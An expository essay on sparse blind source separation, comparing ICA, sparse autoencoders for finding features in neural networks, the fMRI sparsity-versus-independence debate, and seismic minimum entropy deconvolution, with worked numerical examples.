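# Sparse Blind Source Separation as a Model for Finding Features in Neural Networks

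## Unmixing signals when the sources and the mixing are both unknown

Blind source separation is the task of recovering unknown source signals from recordings of their mixtures, without knowing the proportions in which they were mixed. Engineers apply it to speech, electrical recordings of the brain and seismic surveys. Interpretability researchers apply it to the intermediate values a neural network computes, hoping to split them into parts a person can understand.

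In a seismic survey, a crew sends a short pulse into the ground, and each boundary between rock layers returns an echo. A sensor at the surface records the sum of the echoes, each a copy of the pulse with its own delay and strength. Geophysicists call the pulse a wavelet and the recording a trace. Adding up delayed and scaled copies of a signal is called convolution. The delays and strengths describe the rock, but the exact shape of the wavelet is often unknown. Recovering the wavelet, delays, and strengths from the trace alone is called blind deconvolution.

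The usual example of mixing without delays is people talking at a party. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 1999) describes two people speaking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each person. The task is to recover the two voices from the two recordings.

In a language model, the mixture is a vector (a list of numbers) called the activation. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes an activation for every token. The entries of this vector, called neurons, are often hard to interpret individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a small model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is that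 the activation is a sum of many simpler quantities, and that a neuron picks up a share of several of them, much as a microphone picks up several voices.

### The mixing model and its ambiguities

All three cases fit one equation, x = As. At the party, the vector x holds each microphone's reading at one moment, and s holds the value of each source, which here is a speaker's voice. The mixing matrix A has one column per source, which lists how strongly that source reaches each microphone. So x is a sum of the columns of A, each weighted by the value of its source. For a seismic trace, x is the whole recording, s lists the strength of the echo at every possible delay, and the columns of A are copies of the same wavelet shifted to those delays.

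With a known, invertible A, ordinary algebra gives s. With an unknown A the equation has endlessly many solutions. Take any invertible matrix M. Then

x = As = (AM)(M⁻¹s),

so the mixing matrix AM with the sources M⁻¹s fits every recording exactly as well as the truth does. A longer recording does not help, because the identity holds at each moment separately. M may well be a matrix that blends the two voices into each supposed source. Unless one knows something more about A, only an assumption about s can exclude such blends.

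Some choices of M are harmless. Forré (2026) lists them for statistically independent sources in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*. One can reorder the columns of A along with the sources, or multiply a column by any non-zero number and divide its source by the same number. A negative number flips the sign. If the model includes a constant offset, one can also move a constant from a source into the offset. These changes don't matter much to a listener, since a voice at half the volume, or with its waveform upside down, is still the same voice. Analysts usually set the scale by convention, for instance by giving every source unit variance or every column unit length.

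Convolution adds a shift to the list of ambiguities. If the wavelet starts a few samples later and all the echoes come the same number of samples earlier, the trace does not change. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry and Symmetry in Short-and-Sparse Deconvolution*, therefore aim to recover a short signal and a sparse one only up to a common scale and shift. The spacing between echoes can still be recovered, but not their absolute timing. According to *Identifiability and Stability in Blind Deconvolution under Minimal Assumptions* (2015), the shift ambiguity disappears when the signal is sparse in a generic dictionary of patterns instead of in time, because a shifted copy is then no longer sparse.

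### Two speakers and two microphones

Suppose the columns of A are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), so each microphone picks up the nearer speaker at full strength and the other at half. If only the first speaker talks, with s = (2, 0), the microphones record (2, 1). If only the second talks, with s = (0, 3), they record (1.5, 3). If we plot the recordings with one microphone on each axis, the points recorded when the second speaker is silent lie on the line through the origin and (1, 0.5), whatever the first speaker's volume. The points recorded when the first speaker is silent lie on the line through the origin and (0.5, 1). These lines run along the columns of A, so finding them in the plot gives the mixing. *Extraction of Uncorrelated Sparse Sources from Signal Mixtures using a Clustering Method* (2018) uses this observation to find the mixing by looking for the directions in which the points cluster.

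The lines stand out more clearly when the sources are sparser, meaning silent more of the time. Suppose that each person speaks a tenth of the time, independently of the other. Then both are silent 81% of the time, exactly one speaks 18% of the time, and both speak 1% of the time, so about 95% of the non-zero points lie on one of the lines. If each person speaks nine tenths of the time instead, that share falls to about 18%.

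Once the columns of A are known from the lines, inverting A also separates the sources when both people talk. For example, a recording of (3.5, 4) gives s = (2, 3). The lines fix only the directions of the columns, so the first column could also be (2, 1) with a source half as large, and either line could correspond to the first column. This is the same harmless ambiguity of scale and order as before.

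Gaussian sources produce no such lines. If both sources follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance one, the plot shows an elliptical cloud stretched along the diagonal (1, 1), and neither axis of the ellipse is a column of A. A different mixing matrix, with columns of about (1.06, 1.06) and (−0.35, 0.35), produces exactly the same cloud from the same kind of sources, even though one source now reaches both microphones equally and the other reaches them with opposite signs. Forré explains that rotating a vector of independent Gaussians of equal variance leaves its distribution unchanged, so we can't distinguish the rotated sources from the original ones, however much data we have. Hyvärinen and Oja add that a single Gaussian source among non-Gaussian ones causes no problem. They also show that the sources don't have to be sparse, since two uniformly distributed sources fill a parallelogram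 whose edges run along the columns of A.

Sparsity is especially useful when there are more sources than microphones. Add a third speaker whose column is (1, 1). The plot now has a third line, and the three columns are as easy to see as the two were. *A Unified Approach to Sparse Signal Processing* (2009) makes the general point that if at most one source is active at a time, one can work out the columns individually even with fewer mixtures than sources. But A now has two rows and three columns, so it has no inverse. The recording (3.5, 4) could come from the first speaker at 2 and the second at 3, or from the second at 1 and the third at 3. Both explanations use two speakers and positive volumes. The recording (2, 1) has only one explanation with a single speaker, and every other explanation needs at least two. So when a mixture is overcomplete, meaning it has more sources than dimensions,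 sparsity is also needed to identify the active sources at each moment once the columns are known. How few sources must be active for the choice to be unique depends on the geometry of the columns.

### Features in superposition

To apply this picture to neural networks, we treat the network's features as the sources. A feature is a variable that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French or whether an image contains a curve, but the word has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), from which most current work on the subject descends, considers three working definitions without committing to any of them. It does assume that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The features may be complicated functions of the input; only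 the step from features to activation has to be linear. That step is x = As, where the columns of A are the feature directions.

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions, along directions that overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to do this. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five synthetic features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. It kept more of them when they were mostly zero, but the overlap caused some interference, meaning that an active feature looked like slight activity in the features whose directions overlapped with its own.

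*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h, equal to the first feature minus the second. Applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to h recovers the first feature, and applying it to −h recovers the second. This fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and both outputs are zero. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active once in 10,000 inputs, and the readout accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. Without the ReLU, a readout never accounts for more than half of the variance, however sparse the features are.

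Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, like the one that responds to citations and Korean text, are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each align with their own neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The feature directions are still at right angles, and the layer holds no more features than it has dimensions.

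### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer holds a sparse sum of many features, one could try to recover them by blind source separation. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network for this purpose. Bricken and colleagues brought it to prominence in 2023 by training SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model. Their SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 units, which they called features. Many later researchers call the units latents, which leaves open whether they match anything that the network being studied represents.

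An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a code z, a list with one entry per latent:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c).

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = Dz + b.

W and D are matrices, and b and c are vectors of constants; training sets all four. The columns of D form the dictionary, which plays the part of the mixing matrix A, while z plays the part of s. Nobody supplies the right answer for either. Training only minimises a loss that measures how well the SAE reproduces its own input and how much activity it needs to do so:

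loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, weighted by the constant λ. This penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, which equals the sum of the entries themselves because the ReLU leaves none negative.

The columns of D are fixed at length one. Without this rule, the otherwise harmless ambiguity of scale would let training halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every entry of the code and doubling every column.

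The two-speaker example shows why the penalty can lead to the right dictionary. An SAE with two latents could have a dictionary that points along the columns of A or one that points along the two microphone axes. Both reproduce the recording (2, 1) exactly. The first uses a code of about (2.24, 0) and the second uses (2, 1), so the penalties are 2.24 and 3 before multiplication by λ. For the recording (1.5, 3), they are 3.35 and 4.5. If the speakers' volumes are never negative and each speaker sometimes talks alone, no other pair of directions can reproduce all the data with non-negative weights at a lower penalty than the columns of A.

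Because the L1 penalty penalizes the size of each entry as well as its presence, training shrinks the code somewhat below the values that would reconstruct the activation best. A common alternative is the TopK rule, which drops the penalty, keeps the k largest entries that the encoder computes for each input and sets the others to zero. This lets researchers choose the number of non-zero entries, or L0, directly. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE of this type with 16 million latents, trained on activations of GPT-4.

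An encoder that consists of one linear map and a ReLU is a crude way to find sparse codes. Finding the sparsest code for a given dictionary is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every case, and older dictionary learning algorithms search for a good code through many rounds of calculation per data point. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these algorithms but chose the simpler encoder because it can handle billions of data points and has roughly the same power as a layer of the network under study. They worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot read. That worry is reasonable, but the simpler encoder is less able to find the sparsest code.

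### From latents to features

A feature is identifiable if unlimited data and perfect optimisation would determine it, up to harmless changes such as order and scale. It is recoverable if an actual algorithm can also find it from a finite amount of data. Two Gaussian voices are not identifiable, so no algorithm can separate them. SAEs, however, can miss identifiable features because of the algorithm alone. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that SAEs fail to reach optimal recovery in a setting where compressed sensing theory guarantees a unique sparse code, and they attribute the failure to the simple encoder. More expressive encoders recovered the codes better.

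Padding a dictionary with zeros is also a harmless change. Nobody knows how many features a layer holds, so an SAE may have more latents than it needs. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore counts recovery as complete if the solution matches the true features after reordering and padding with zeros for the unused latents.

Good reconstruction is not evidence for either property. In the Gaussian example, the true mixing matrix and the alternative both reproduce every recording without error. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number for judging whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory, so they relied on reconstruction error, how often latents fire, manual inspection, and toy models with known answers.

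The argument for taking the latents of a trained SAE to be the network's features therefore has to rest on premises about the network and about training:

1. Activations are linear sums of features.
2. The features are sparse.
3. The directions of the features, and the patterns in which they occur together, are varied enough that only one sparse decomposition fits.
4. Training finds that decomposition.

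Conclusion: the learned latents are the network's features.

The first three premises together would make the features identifiable, and the fourth would make them recoverable. Klindt and colleagues found some direct evidence for the first premise when they gave an image-recognition network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The activations for the first two pictures added up to roughly the activation for the third. In ten further examples, adding activations also beat a baseline, while adding raw pixels did not. The test was small and used easily separable objects, so it supports additivity for those objects more than for everything a network represents.

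Theory supports the first premise only under a condition that is hard to reconcile with superposition. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, consider a network trained to classify inputs that arise from hidden variables. They count the independent directions in those variables that affect the labels. If the layer has at least that many dimensions, the part of the activation that the classifier uses is a linear function of the variables at the optimum of training. If the layer is narrower, this function is generically nonlinear. In their simulations with eight such directions, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one at widths of two, four and six, and the two did equally well at eight and above.

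A network with more features than dimensions can still meet this requirement, because the labels may depend on many features through a smaller number of combinations, and the layer only has to be as wide as that number. Zhou and Klindt prove that sparse features then have a unique sparse solution, provided that the combinations keep different sparse patterns distinct. Whether large language models meet this condition is an empirical question, and the theorem assumes a perfect optimum, which real training does not reach.

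If any premise fails, the failure can also go unnoticed, because an SAE still returns a dictionary and a reconstruction. Shi and colleagues write that several latents may then share one feature, a latent may absorb properties that belong to another, and a second training run may produce different latents from the same activations.

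## What sparse means, and how it differs from independent

The premise that features are sparse can mean three different things, and it is easy to confuse all three with statistical independence:

1. Few sources are active at once, so the code for each data point has few non-zero entries. L0 counts them.
2. Each source is rarely active over the whole data set.
3. Each source has heavy tails, meaning that most of its values lie near zero and a few are very large. Excess kurtosis measures this.
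4. The sources are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others.

The average L0 equals the sum of the rates at which the sources are active, so the first two properties are related, but neither guarantees the other. If a layer has 10,000 sources and each is active 1% of the time, every source is rare, but an average data point contains 100 of them. If a layer instead has one source that is always active and a thousand that almost never are, L0 stays close to one even though the first source isn't sparse. The TopK rule limits how many latents fire on each input, but it doesn't stop a latent from firing on every input.

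### L0 and L1

L0 works badly on noisy data. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, point out that it counts a tiny value the same as a large one, so a little noise can make every entry count as nonzero. One can count only entries above a threshold, but then the result depends on the threshold. L0 also gives an optimiser no gradient to follow, because a small change in an entry usually doesn't change the count.

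L1 does have a usable gradient. Among codes with the same sum of squares, L1 is lower when fewer entries hold most of the total. For example, (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have a sum of squares of 25, but their L1 values are 5 and 7. Without a constraint like this fixed sum of squares, L1 is a poor measure of sparsity. Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures against six requirements. Two of these are that sparsity should fall when some of a large entry's value is moved to a small one, and that it should stay the same when all entries double. L1 fails both, since it is 4 for both (4, 0) and (3, 1), and it doubles when the entries do. Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, met all six. In an SAE, the reconstruction error and the fixed column lengths supply the missing constraint.

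### The Laplace prior behind the L1 penalty

The L1 penalty also follows from a probabilistic model. Suppose that the data are x = As plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and that each source independently follows a Laplace distribution, with a density proportional to exp(−|s|/b). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code s given the data x is proportional to

exp(−‖x − As‖²/2σ²) · exp(−(|s₁| + |s₂| + …)/b).

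The maximum a posteriori estimate is the code that makes this as large as possible. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² turns the problem into minimising

‖x − As‖² + λ(|s₁| + |s₂| + …), with λ = 2σ²/b.

For a fixed dictionary, this is the SAE's loss. The penalty is heavier when the data are noisier or the sources are typically smaller. According to *Efficient Representations of Signals in Nonlinear Signal Processing* (2021), for every λ there is a cap on L1 such that minimising the error under the cap gives the same code as the penalty.

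With a single source whose column has length one, the best s is x moved towards zero by λ/2, or exactly zero if |x| is smaller than λ/2. For λ = 1, an x of 0.4 becomes 0, an x of 2 becomes 1.5, and an x of 10 becomes 9.5. The penalty therefore removes small values, which are often noise, but it also takes 0.5 off large values, which are almost certainly not noise. A Gaussian prior would instead give a penalty of λs², which would halve all three values. None would become zero, because the slope of s² vanishes near zero while the slope of |s| does not.

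The Laplace distribution itself is not sparse. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) notes that its samples are almost surely non-zero. In *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics*, Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011) derive how closely a few large entries can approximate a long vector of such samples. By their formula, the largest tenth of the entries account for about 60% of the sum of squares, compared with about 44% for a Gaussian vector and 100% for a vector in which only a tenth of the entries are non-zero.

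Gribonval and colleagues also consider recovering a long Laplace vector from a smaller number of random measurements. When the number of measurements is below about 15% of the vector's length, ordinary least squares beats even a sparse method that is given the positions of the largest entries. They therefore reject the idea that L1 methods succeed because real data follow a Laplace distribution. They attribute the success to the penalty's sharp corner at zero, combined with data that are close to sparse. *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (2018) warns that using L1 doesn't imply belief in a Laplace prior. Similarly, researchers can train an SAE with an L1 penalty without assuming that its features follow a Laplace distribution.

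### Excess kurtosis and why mixing lowers it

For a source with mean zero, excess kurtosis is E[s⁴]/(E[s²])² − 3, where E denotes the average. Suppose that a source is Gaussian with variance σ² with probability p, and zero otherwise. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is 3σ⁴, so E[s²] = pσ² and E[s⁴] = 3pσ⁴. The excess kurtosis is then

3pσ⁴/(pσ²)² − 3 = 3/p − 3.

This excess kurtosis is 297 for a source that is active 1% of the time, 3 for one that is active half the time, and 0 for one that is always active. A source with a Laplace distribution also has an excess kurtosis of 3, even though the source is never exactly zero, so kurtosis alone doesn't show how often a source is active.

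Mixing independent sources brings their excess kurtosis closer to zero. Hyvärinen and Oja define kurtosis without dividing by the squared variance, as E[s⁴] − 3(E[s²])². This undivided kurtosis adds up across independent variables, and multiplying a variable by α multiplies its undivided kurtosis by α⁴. If n independent sources each have variance v and excess kurtosis K, their sum has undivided kurtosis nKv² and variance nv, so its excess kurtosis is nKv²/(nv)² = K/n. An equally weighted sum of 100 sources that are each active 1% of the time has an excess kurtosis of only 2.97, about that of a single Laplace variable.

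ICA uses this effect in reverse. Its algorithms usually begin by whitening the data, transforming it linearly so that all directions have the same variance. After that, only a rotation remains unknown. Any projection of whitened data is a weighted sum of the sources in which the squares of the weights add up to one, and its excess kurtosis is the sum of each source's excess kurtosis times the fourth power of its weight. If two sources each have an excess kurtosis of 297, the projection has an excess kurtosis of 297 along either source and 148.5 halfway between them. FastICA, a widely used ICA algorithm, can therefore find a source by rotating the direction of projection until the result is as non-Gaussian as possible.

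### Sources that have some of the properties but not others

Five simple pairs of sources show how the properties come apart.

| Pair of sources | Zero most of the time? | Excess kurtosis of each | Independent? | Directions identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian 1% of the time, separately | Yes | 297 | Yes | Yes |
| Laplace | No | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Fair ±1 coins | No | −2 | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian 1% of the time, always together | Yes | 297 | No | No |
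| Gaussian with a shared random scale | No | 13.5 | No | No |

A fair coin that takes the values 1 and −1 is never zero. Its second and fourth moments are both 1, so its excess kurtosis is −2, the lowest value possible. An equal sum of two independent coins has an excess kurtosis of −1, which is closer to the Gaussian value of zero, so ICA can separate the coins by looking for the projections whose excess kurtosis is furthest from zero.

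Looking for sparsity would give the wrong answer here. At every toss, either the coins match and their difference is zero, or they don't match and their sum is zero. The sum and difference therefore have exactly one non-zero entry per toss, while the true sources have two. The wrong answer also has a lower L1 norm, about 1.41 against 2 for the coins, when the sum and difference are scaled to the same variance as the coins. Hyvärinen and Oja use the same distribution to show that uncorrelated variables can be dependent. Their pair of variables takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often, so whenever one variable is non-zero the other is zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two independent coins, up to scale.

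Next, suppose two sources are each active 1% of the time, always at the same moments, with independent Gaussian values. Each has an excess kurtosis of 297, but neither appears alone, so the plot has no lines along the columns of A. After whitening, the active points form a round Gaussian cloud that looks the same after any rotation, and the excess kurtosis of the data is 297 in every direction. Values from a different distribution, such as Laplace, would reveal the directions, but the timing still would not help. If one source were always twice the other, the points would form a single line, and no method could separate the two sources.

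The last case is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a single random number. Suppose this number is 1 nine times out of ten and 5 otherwise. Every projection of the vector then has an excess kurtosis of about 13.5, but the vector has no sparse parts, since no direction differs from any other and no entry is exactly zero. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* notes that one can write heavy-tailed distributions as Gaussians with a random scale. If each source has its own independent scale, the sources are independent and ICA can find them. A shared scale makes the sources dependent, because they tend to be large at the same time. So if the overall size of a language model's activations varies a lot between tokens, high kurtosis along some direction is weak evidence for a sparse feature there.

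### The dispute over brain imaging

Neuroscientists have argued over whether sparsity or independence makes ICA work in practice. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain called voxels. Researchers model the scans as sums of spatial maps whose strengths vary over time, then use ICA to recover the maps, treating voxels as data points. *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* (Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues, 2009) argues that the two most popular algorithms, FastICA and Infomax, succeed at this because the maps are sparse.

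They tested the algorithms on pairs of artificial maps of 100 by 100 voxels. Each map had an active rectangle, with values varying around 2, and a background, with values varying around −1. The values followed logistic distributions, which are bell-shaped with somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian. The maps were independent if the rectangles overlapped exactly as much as chance would predict, and sliding one rectangle away made the maps dependent.

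In one comparison, the rectangles covered 15% and 20% of the grid and the active values had half the spread of the background. FastICA and Infomax both failed to separate the maps when they were independent, but succeeded when the rectangles didn't overlap, which made the maps dependent. A slower ICA algorithm that also learned the distributions of the sources succeeded on the independent maps and did worse on the dependent ones. The size of the rectangles mattered more than their overlap. At 4% and 5% of the grid, FastICA and Infomax found the maps regardless of overlap. At 48% and 50%, FastICA did best when the maps were independent, and Infomax worked only when there was almost no overlap.

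Daubechies and colleagues then scanned three people watching flashing checkerboard wedges. The algorithms generally recovered the brain's responses better when they analyzed the whole brain than when they analyzed only the area that responded to a full disc, even though the responses could be independent only within that smaller area. The researchers took this as further evidence for sparsity, since the active voxels make up a smaller share of the whole brain. But adding inactive voxels also changes the shape of the distribution, including its kurtosis, so this experiment does not isolate sparsity.

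Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that sparsity was confounded with the shape of the distribution in the artificial maps. Standard Infomax assumes sources whose distributions have a single peak and heavy tails. The medium and large rectangles gave distributions with two peaks and an excess kurtosis close to zero, so Infomax would be expected to fail even though the maps were independent.

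They re-ran the box experiment with the same distributions, but drew the two sources independently to remove the effect of overlap. They also added a very large box that covers about 95% of the grid, the size that gives the highest kurtosis for these distributions. They tested FastICA, versions of Infomax for heavy-tailed ("super") and light-tailed ("sub") sources, and ICA-EBM, a more flexible algorithm that can handle both. Each result is an average over 100 pairs of sources, each with its own random mixing matrix, and ten runs of the algorithm. A separation error of zero is perfect, and they count anything below 0.1 as good.

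| Box | Share active | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax (super) | Infomax (sub) | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4%, 5% | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.950 | 0.039 |
| Medium | 15%, 20% | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Large | 48%, 50% | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.924 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Very large | about 95% | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.976 | 0.015 |

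Daubechies and colleagues measured sparsity by the share of active voxels. By that measure, the very large boxes had almost the lowest sparsity, and FastICA and standard Infomax did best on them. Calhoun and colleagues concluded that these algorithms do not select for sparsity.

I think the very large box is weaker evidence than it looks.

If 95% of the voxels are active, the other 5% stand out just as a small active region stands out from a quiet background. Calhoun and colleagues themselves point out that sparsity depends on which value one treats as zero, and that fMRI researchers normally subtract the mean before running ICA. The very large box is sparse when measured from the typical value of the active region.

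The large boxes are a better test because about half the voxels are active, so neither state is rare. ICA-EBM and the light-tailed Infomax separated these sources almost perfectly, so ICA can separate independent sources that aren't sparse. The standard algorithms still failed on them, as Daubechies and colleagues had found. The re-run used only independent sources, so it could not show whether the standard algorithms need independence. Their earlier success with dependent maps suggests that they don't always need it.

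The two groups also disagreed about an example in which each data point lies mostly along one of two directions. Daubechies and colleagues described the components as Gaussian. They took ICA's success as a sign that it detects sparsity, since it cannot separate Gaussian sources. Calhoun and colleagues showed that each source is a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian. They measured excess kurtoses of 3.06 and 3.52, close to the value of 3 for a Gaussian source that is zero half the time. Calhoun and colleagues were right that ordinary ICA should separate such sources, but the sources are not independent, because one is large exactly when the other is small.

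Daubechies and colleagues also suggested that the two standard algorithms might favour sparse sources because both implicitly assume densities proportional to exp(−α|s|^γ). With γ = 1 this is the Laplace prior, which leads to the L1 penalty. For whitened data with as many sources as dimensions, maximum-likelihood ICA with Laplace sources is exactly a search for the rotation that minimises the sources' L1 norm. This fits the remark in *ICA-based sparse feature recovery from fMRI datasets* (2010) that ICA amounts to sparse coding when the data come from sparse sources.

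Later researchers have tried to use both assumptions together. *Development of ICA and IVA Algorithms with Application to Medical Image Analysis* (2018) argues for a method that lets the user control the weight of each. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Brain Network Estimation with Sparse ICA in Non-Human Primate Neuroimaging*, tested an algorithm called Sparse ICA on noisy mixtures of three images shaped like digits. Over 90 trials, its results had an average correlation of 0.96 with the true images, while none of eleven other ICA algorithms exceeded 0.84. The images were exactly zero outside the digits, which suits a sparse method. The algorithm looks for a rotation of the whitened data that can be closely approximated by a matrix with a low L1 norm, and has no separate term for independence. With more sources than dimensions, as in superposition, no rotation can give every source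 its own axis, so this method cannot be used.

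## Seismic spikes and the cases where a sparse prior picks the wrong answer

In 1978, long before anyone trained an SAE, the geophysicist Ralphe Wiggins proposed minimum entropy deconvolution (MED) to recover spiky sources. MED looks for the filter that makes a seismic trace as spiky as possible. Like FastICA, it maximises a form of kurtosis, but it searches over filters rather than rotations.

Let y be the trace, h the wavelet and x the reflectivity, which is the list of echo strengths at every possible delay. (Earlier, x stood for the recording; here it is the hidden series.) Without noise, y = h * x, where * means convolution. The task is to find a filter f that undoes the wavelet, so that f * y is close to x.

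### How minimum entropy deconvolution works

MED scores a candidate output u = f * y by its varimax norm,

V = (u₁⁴ + u₂⁴ + …) / (u₁² + u₂² + …)².

V is 1 for a single spike among zeros and has its minimum, 1/N, when all N samples have the same magnitude. For a series with mean zero, N·V − 3 is the excess kurtosis. Wiggins used "minimum entropy" to mean maximum order, and he considered a series with a few isolated spikes highly ordered.

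Sacchi (2002), in *Statistical and Transform Methods in Geophysical Signal Processing*, derives the search by setting the derivative of V with respect to each filter entry to zero. The resulting equation has f on both sides, so one solves it by repetition:

1. Start with a filter that consists of a single 1, which leaves the trace as it is.
2. Apply the current filter to the trace to get u.
3. Cube every value of u and rescale the result. This is the target.
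4. Find the filter of a fixed length that brings the trace closest to the target in the least-squares sense.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new filter, until V stops rising.

Cubing exaggerates differences in size. Outputs of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 become targets of 1, 0.125 and 0.001, so the next filter, fitted to those targets, tends to keep the largest echo and shrink the others.

The filter in step 4 must have a fixed length, because a filter of unlimited length could turn the entire trace into one spike. This would give V its highest possible value and erase all information about the geology. Sacchi writes that a proper choice of length leads to a useful maximum, so the method already depends on keeping the search away from the highest possible V.

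### Why convolution makes spikes look Gaussian

Each sample of the trace is a weighted sum of neighbouring reflectivity values, with the wavelet's entries as the weights. Suppose these values are independent and all follow one distribution with excess kurtosis K. The rule for the kurtosis of sums then gives the trace an excess kurtosis of

K · (h₁⁴ + h₂⁴ + …) / (h₁² + h₂² + …)².

The fraction is the varimax norm of the wavelet, V(h). For a crude wavelet (1, −2, 1) it is 18/36, or 0.5. If one sample in ten holds an echo and the echo strengths are Gaussian, K is 27 and the trace has an excess kurtosis of half that, 13.5.

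Applying f to the trace has the same effect as applying the combined filter f * h to the reflectivity, so the output has an excess kurtosis of K·V(f * h). V reaches its maximum of 1 only for a single spike, so if K is positive, the output's excess kurtosis is highest exactly when f undoes the wavelet, up to scale and shift. This argument requires unlimited data, independent reflectivity values and a filter that can invert the wavelet, but it holds even if most of the reflectivity is nonzero.

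Kurtosis can also distinguish wavelets that older methods could not. Those methods relied on the autocorrelation of the trace, meaning its correlation with delayed copies of itself. The wavelets (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have the same autocorrelation, so choosing between them required an assumption, usually that the wavelet was "minimum phase", with its energy as early as possible. Suppose the true wavelet is (0.5, 1) but the filter inverts (1, 0.5). Each echo then comes out as (0.5, 0.75, −0.375, 0.19, …) instead of one spike. The output's autocorrelation exactly matches the reflectivity's, but its excess kurtosis is only 40% as large, so MED can detect the mistake.

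### How the method fared

Interest in MED lasted until the mid-1980s. In *Robust wavelet estimation and blind deconvolution of noisy surface seismics*, Van der Baan and Pham (2008) describe two shortcomings of MED, citing Wiggins himself (1985) and Longbottom, Walden and White (1988). MED tends to emphasise the largest reflector at the expense of the others, and it is unstable when the wavelet covers a narrow range of frequencies.

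The second problem arises because a trace holds no information at frequencies that the wavelet lacks, so infinitely many reflectivity series fit it equally well. MED fails when the wavelet's bandwidth is smaller than its principal frequency. This limit is about 1.6 octaves (doublings of frequency), as in a band from 10 to 30 Hz, which is 20 Hz wide and centred on 20 Hz.

*Entropy guided deconvolution of seismic signals*, a patent application by Wiggins filed in 1984, described a trace that was too close to Gaussian for MED to work well. His replacement built the filter from a chain of two-term operators. The autocorrelation of the trace fixed the size of each operator's second term, but the operator could still take the form (1, 0, …, a) or its reverse, (a, 0, …, 1). These have the same autocorrelation, so the algorithm used kurtosis only to choose between them, keeping whichever gave the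 higher varimax norm.

Later users found MED's results too sparse. Meléndez Martínez and Sacchi (2010), in *n-th root entropy functions for blind deconvolution*, report that it gives sections an unrealistic seismic character, loses small reflections and distorts the relative amplitudes of the rest. They replaced the cubing step with gentler functions and tested both on a synthetic trace. For one reflector, the ratio between the true and estimated amplitudes was about 80% with the gentler functions and about 50% with Wiggins's. Some distortion is unavoidable, because a function that preserved relative amplitudes would not make the trace sparser. Crispi, Jacovitti and colleagues, in *Improved minimum entropy deconvolution*, add that the solution was often ambiguous and that geophysicists turned to cruder but more robust methods.

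One of these methods still maximizes kurtosis but restricts the filter to a single adjustable angle. It assumes that the wavelet shifts the phase of every frequency by the same angle, and it searches for the angle that gives the corrected trace the highest kurtosis. Van der Baan (2008), in *Time-varying wavelet estimation and deconvolution by kurtosis maximization*, averaged the kurtosis over tens of traces and let the angle change with depth. In the deepest part of one real section, the kurtosis was only 0.4 even at the best angle, which he considered too close to Gaussian for a reliable estimate.

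The method can fail even with only one free parameter. Van der Baan and Pham tested it on synthetic data with known wavelets. It recovered a wavelet spanning 9 to 32 Hz almost perfectly. With one spanning 15 to 30 Hz, it recovered only the main lobes, and the echoes still had ringing tails after deconvolution. The narrow band may not be the only cause of this failure, because the second wavelet also shifted different frequencies by different angles, and the method assumes the same angle for all of them.

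### What well logs show about the spikes

Engineers lower instruments into boreholes to measure the density of the rock and the speed of sound in it. The product of the two is the acoustic impedance. If it changes from I₁ to I₂ at a boundary, the reflection coefficient is (I₂ − I₁)/(I₂ + I₁). These coefficients give a reflectivity series without any deconvolution.

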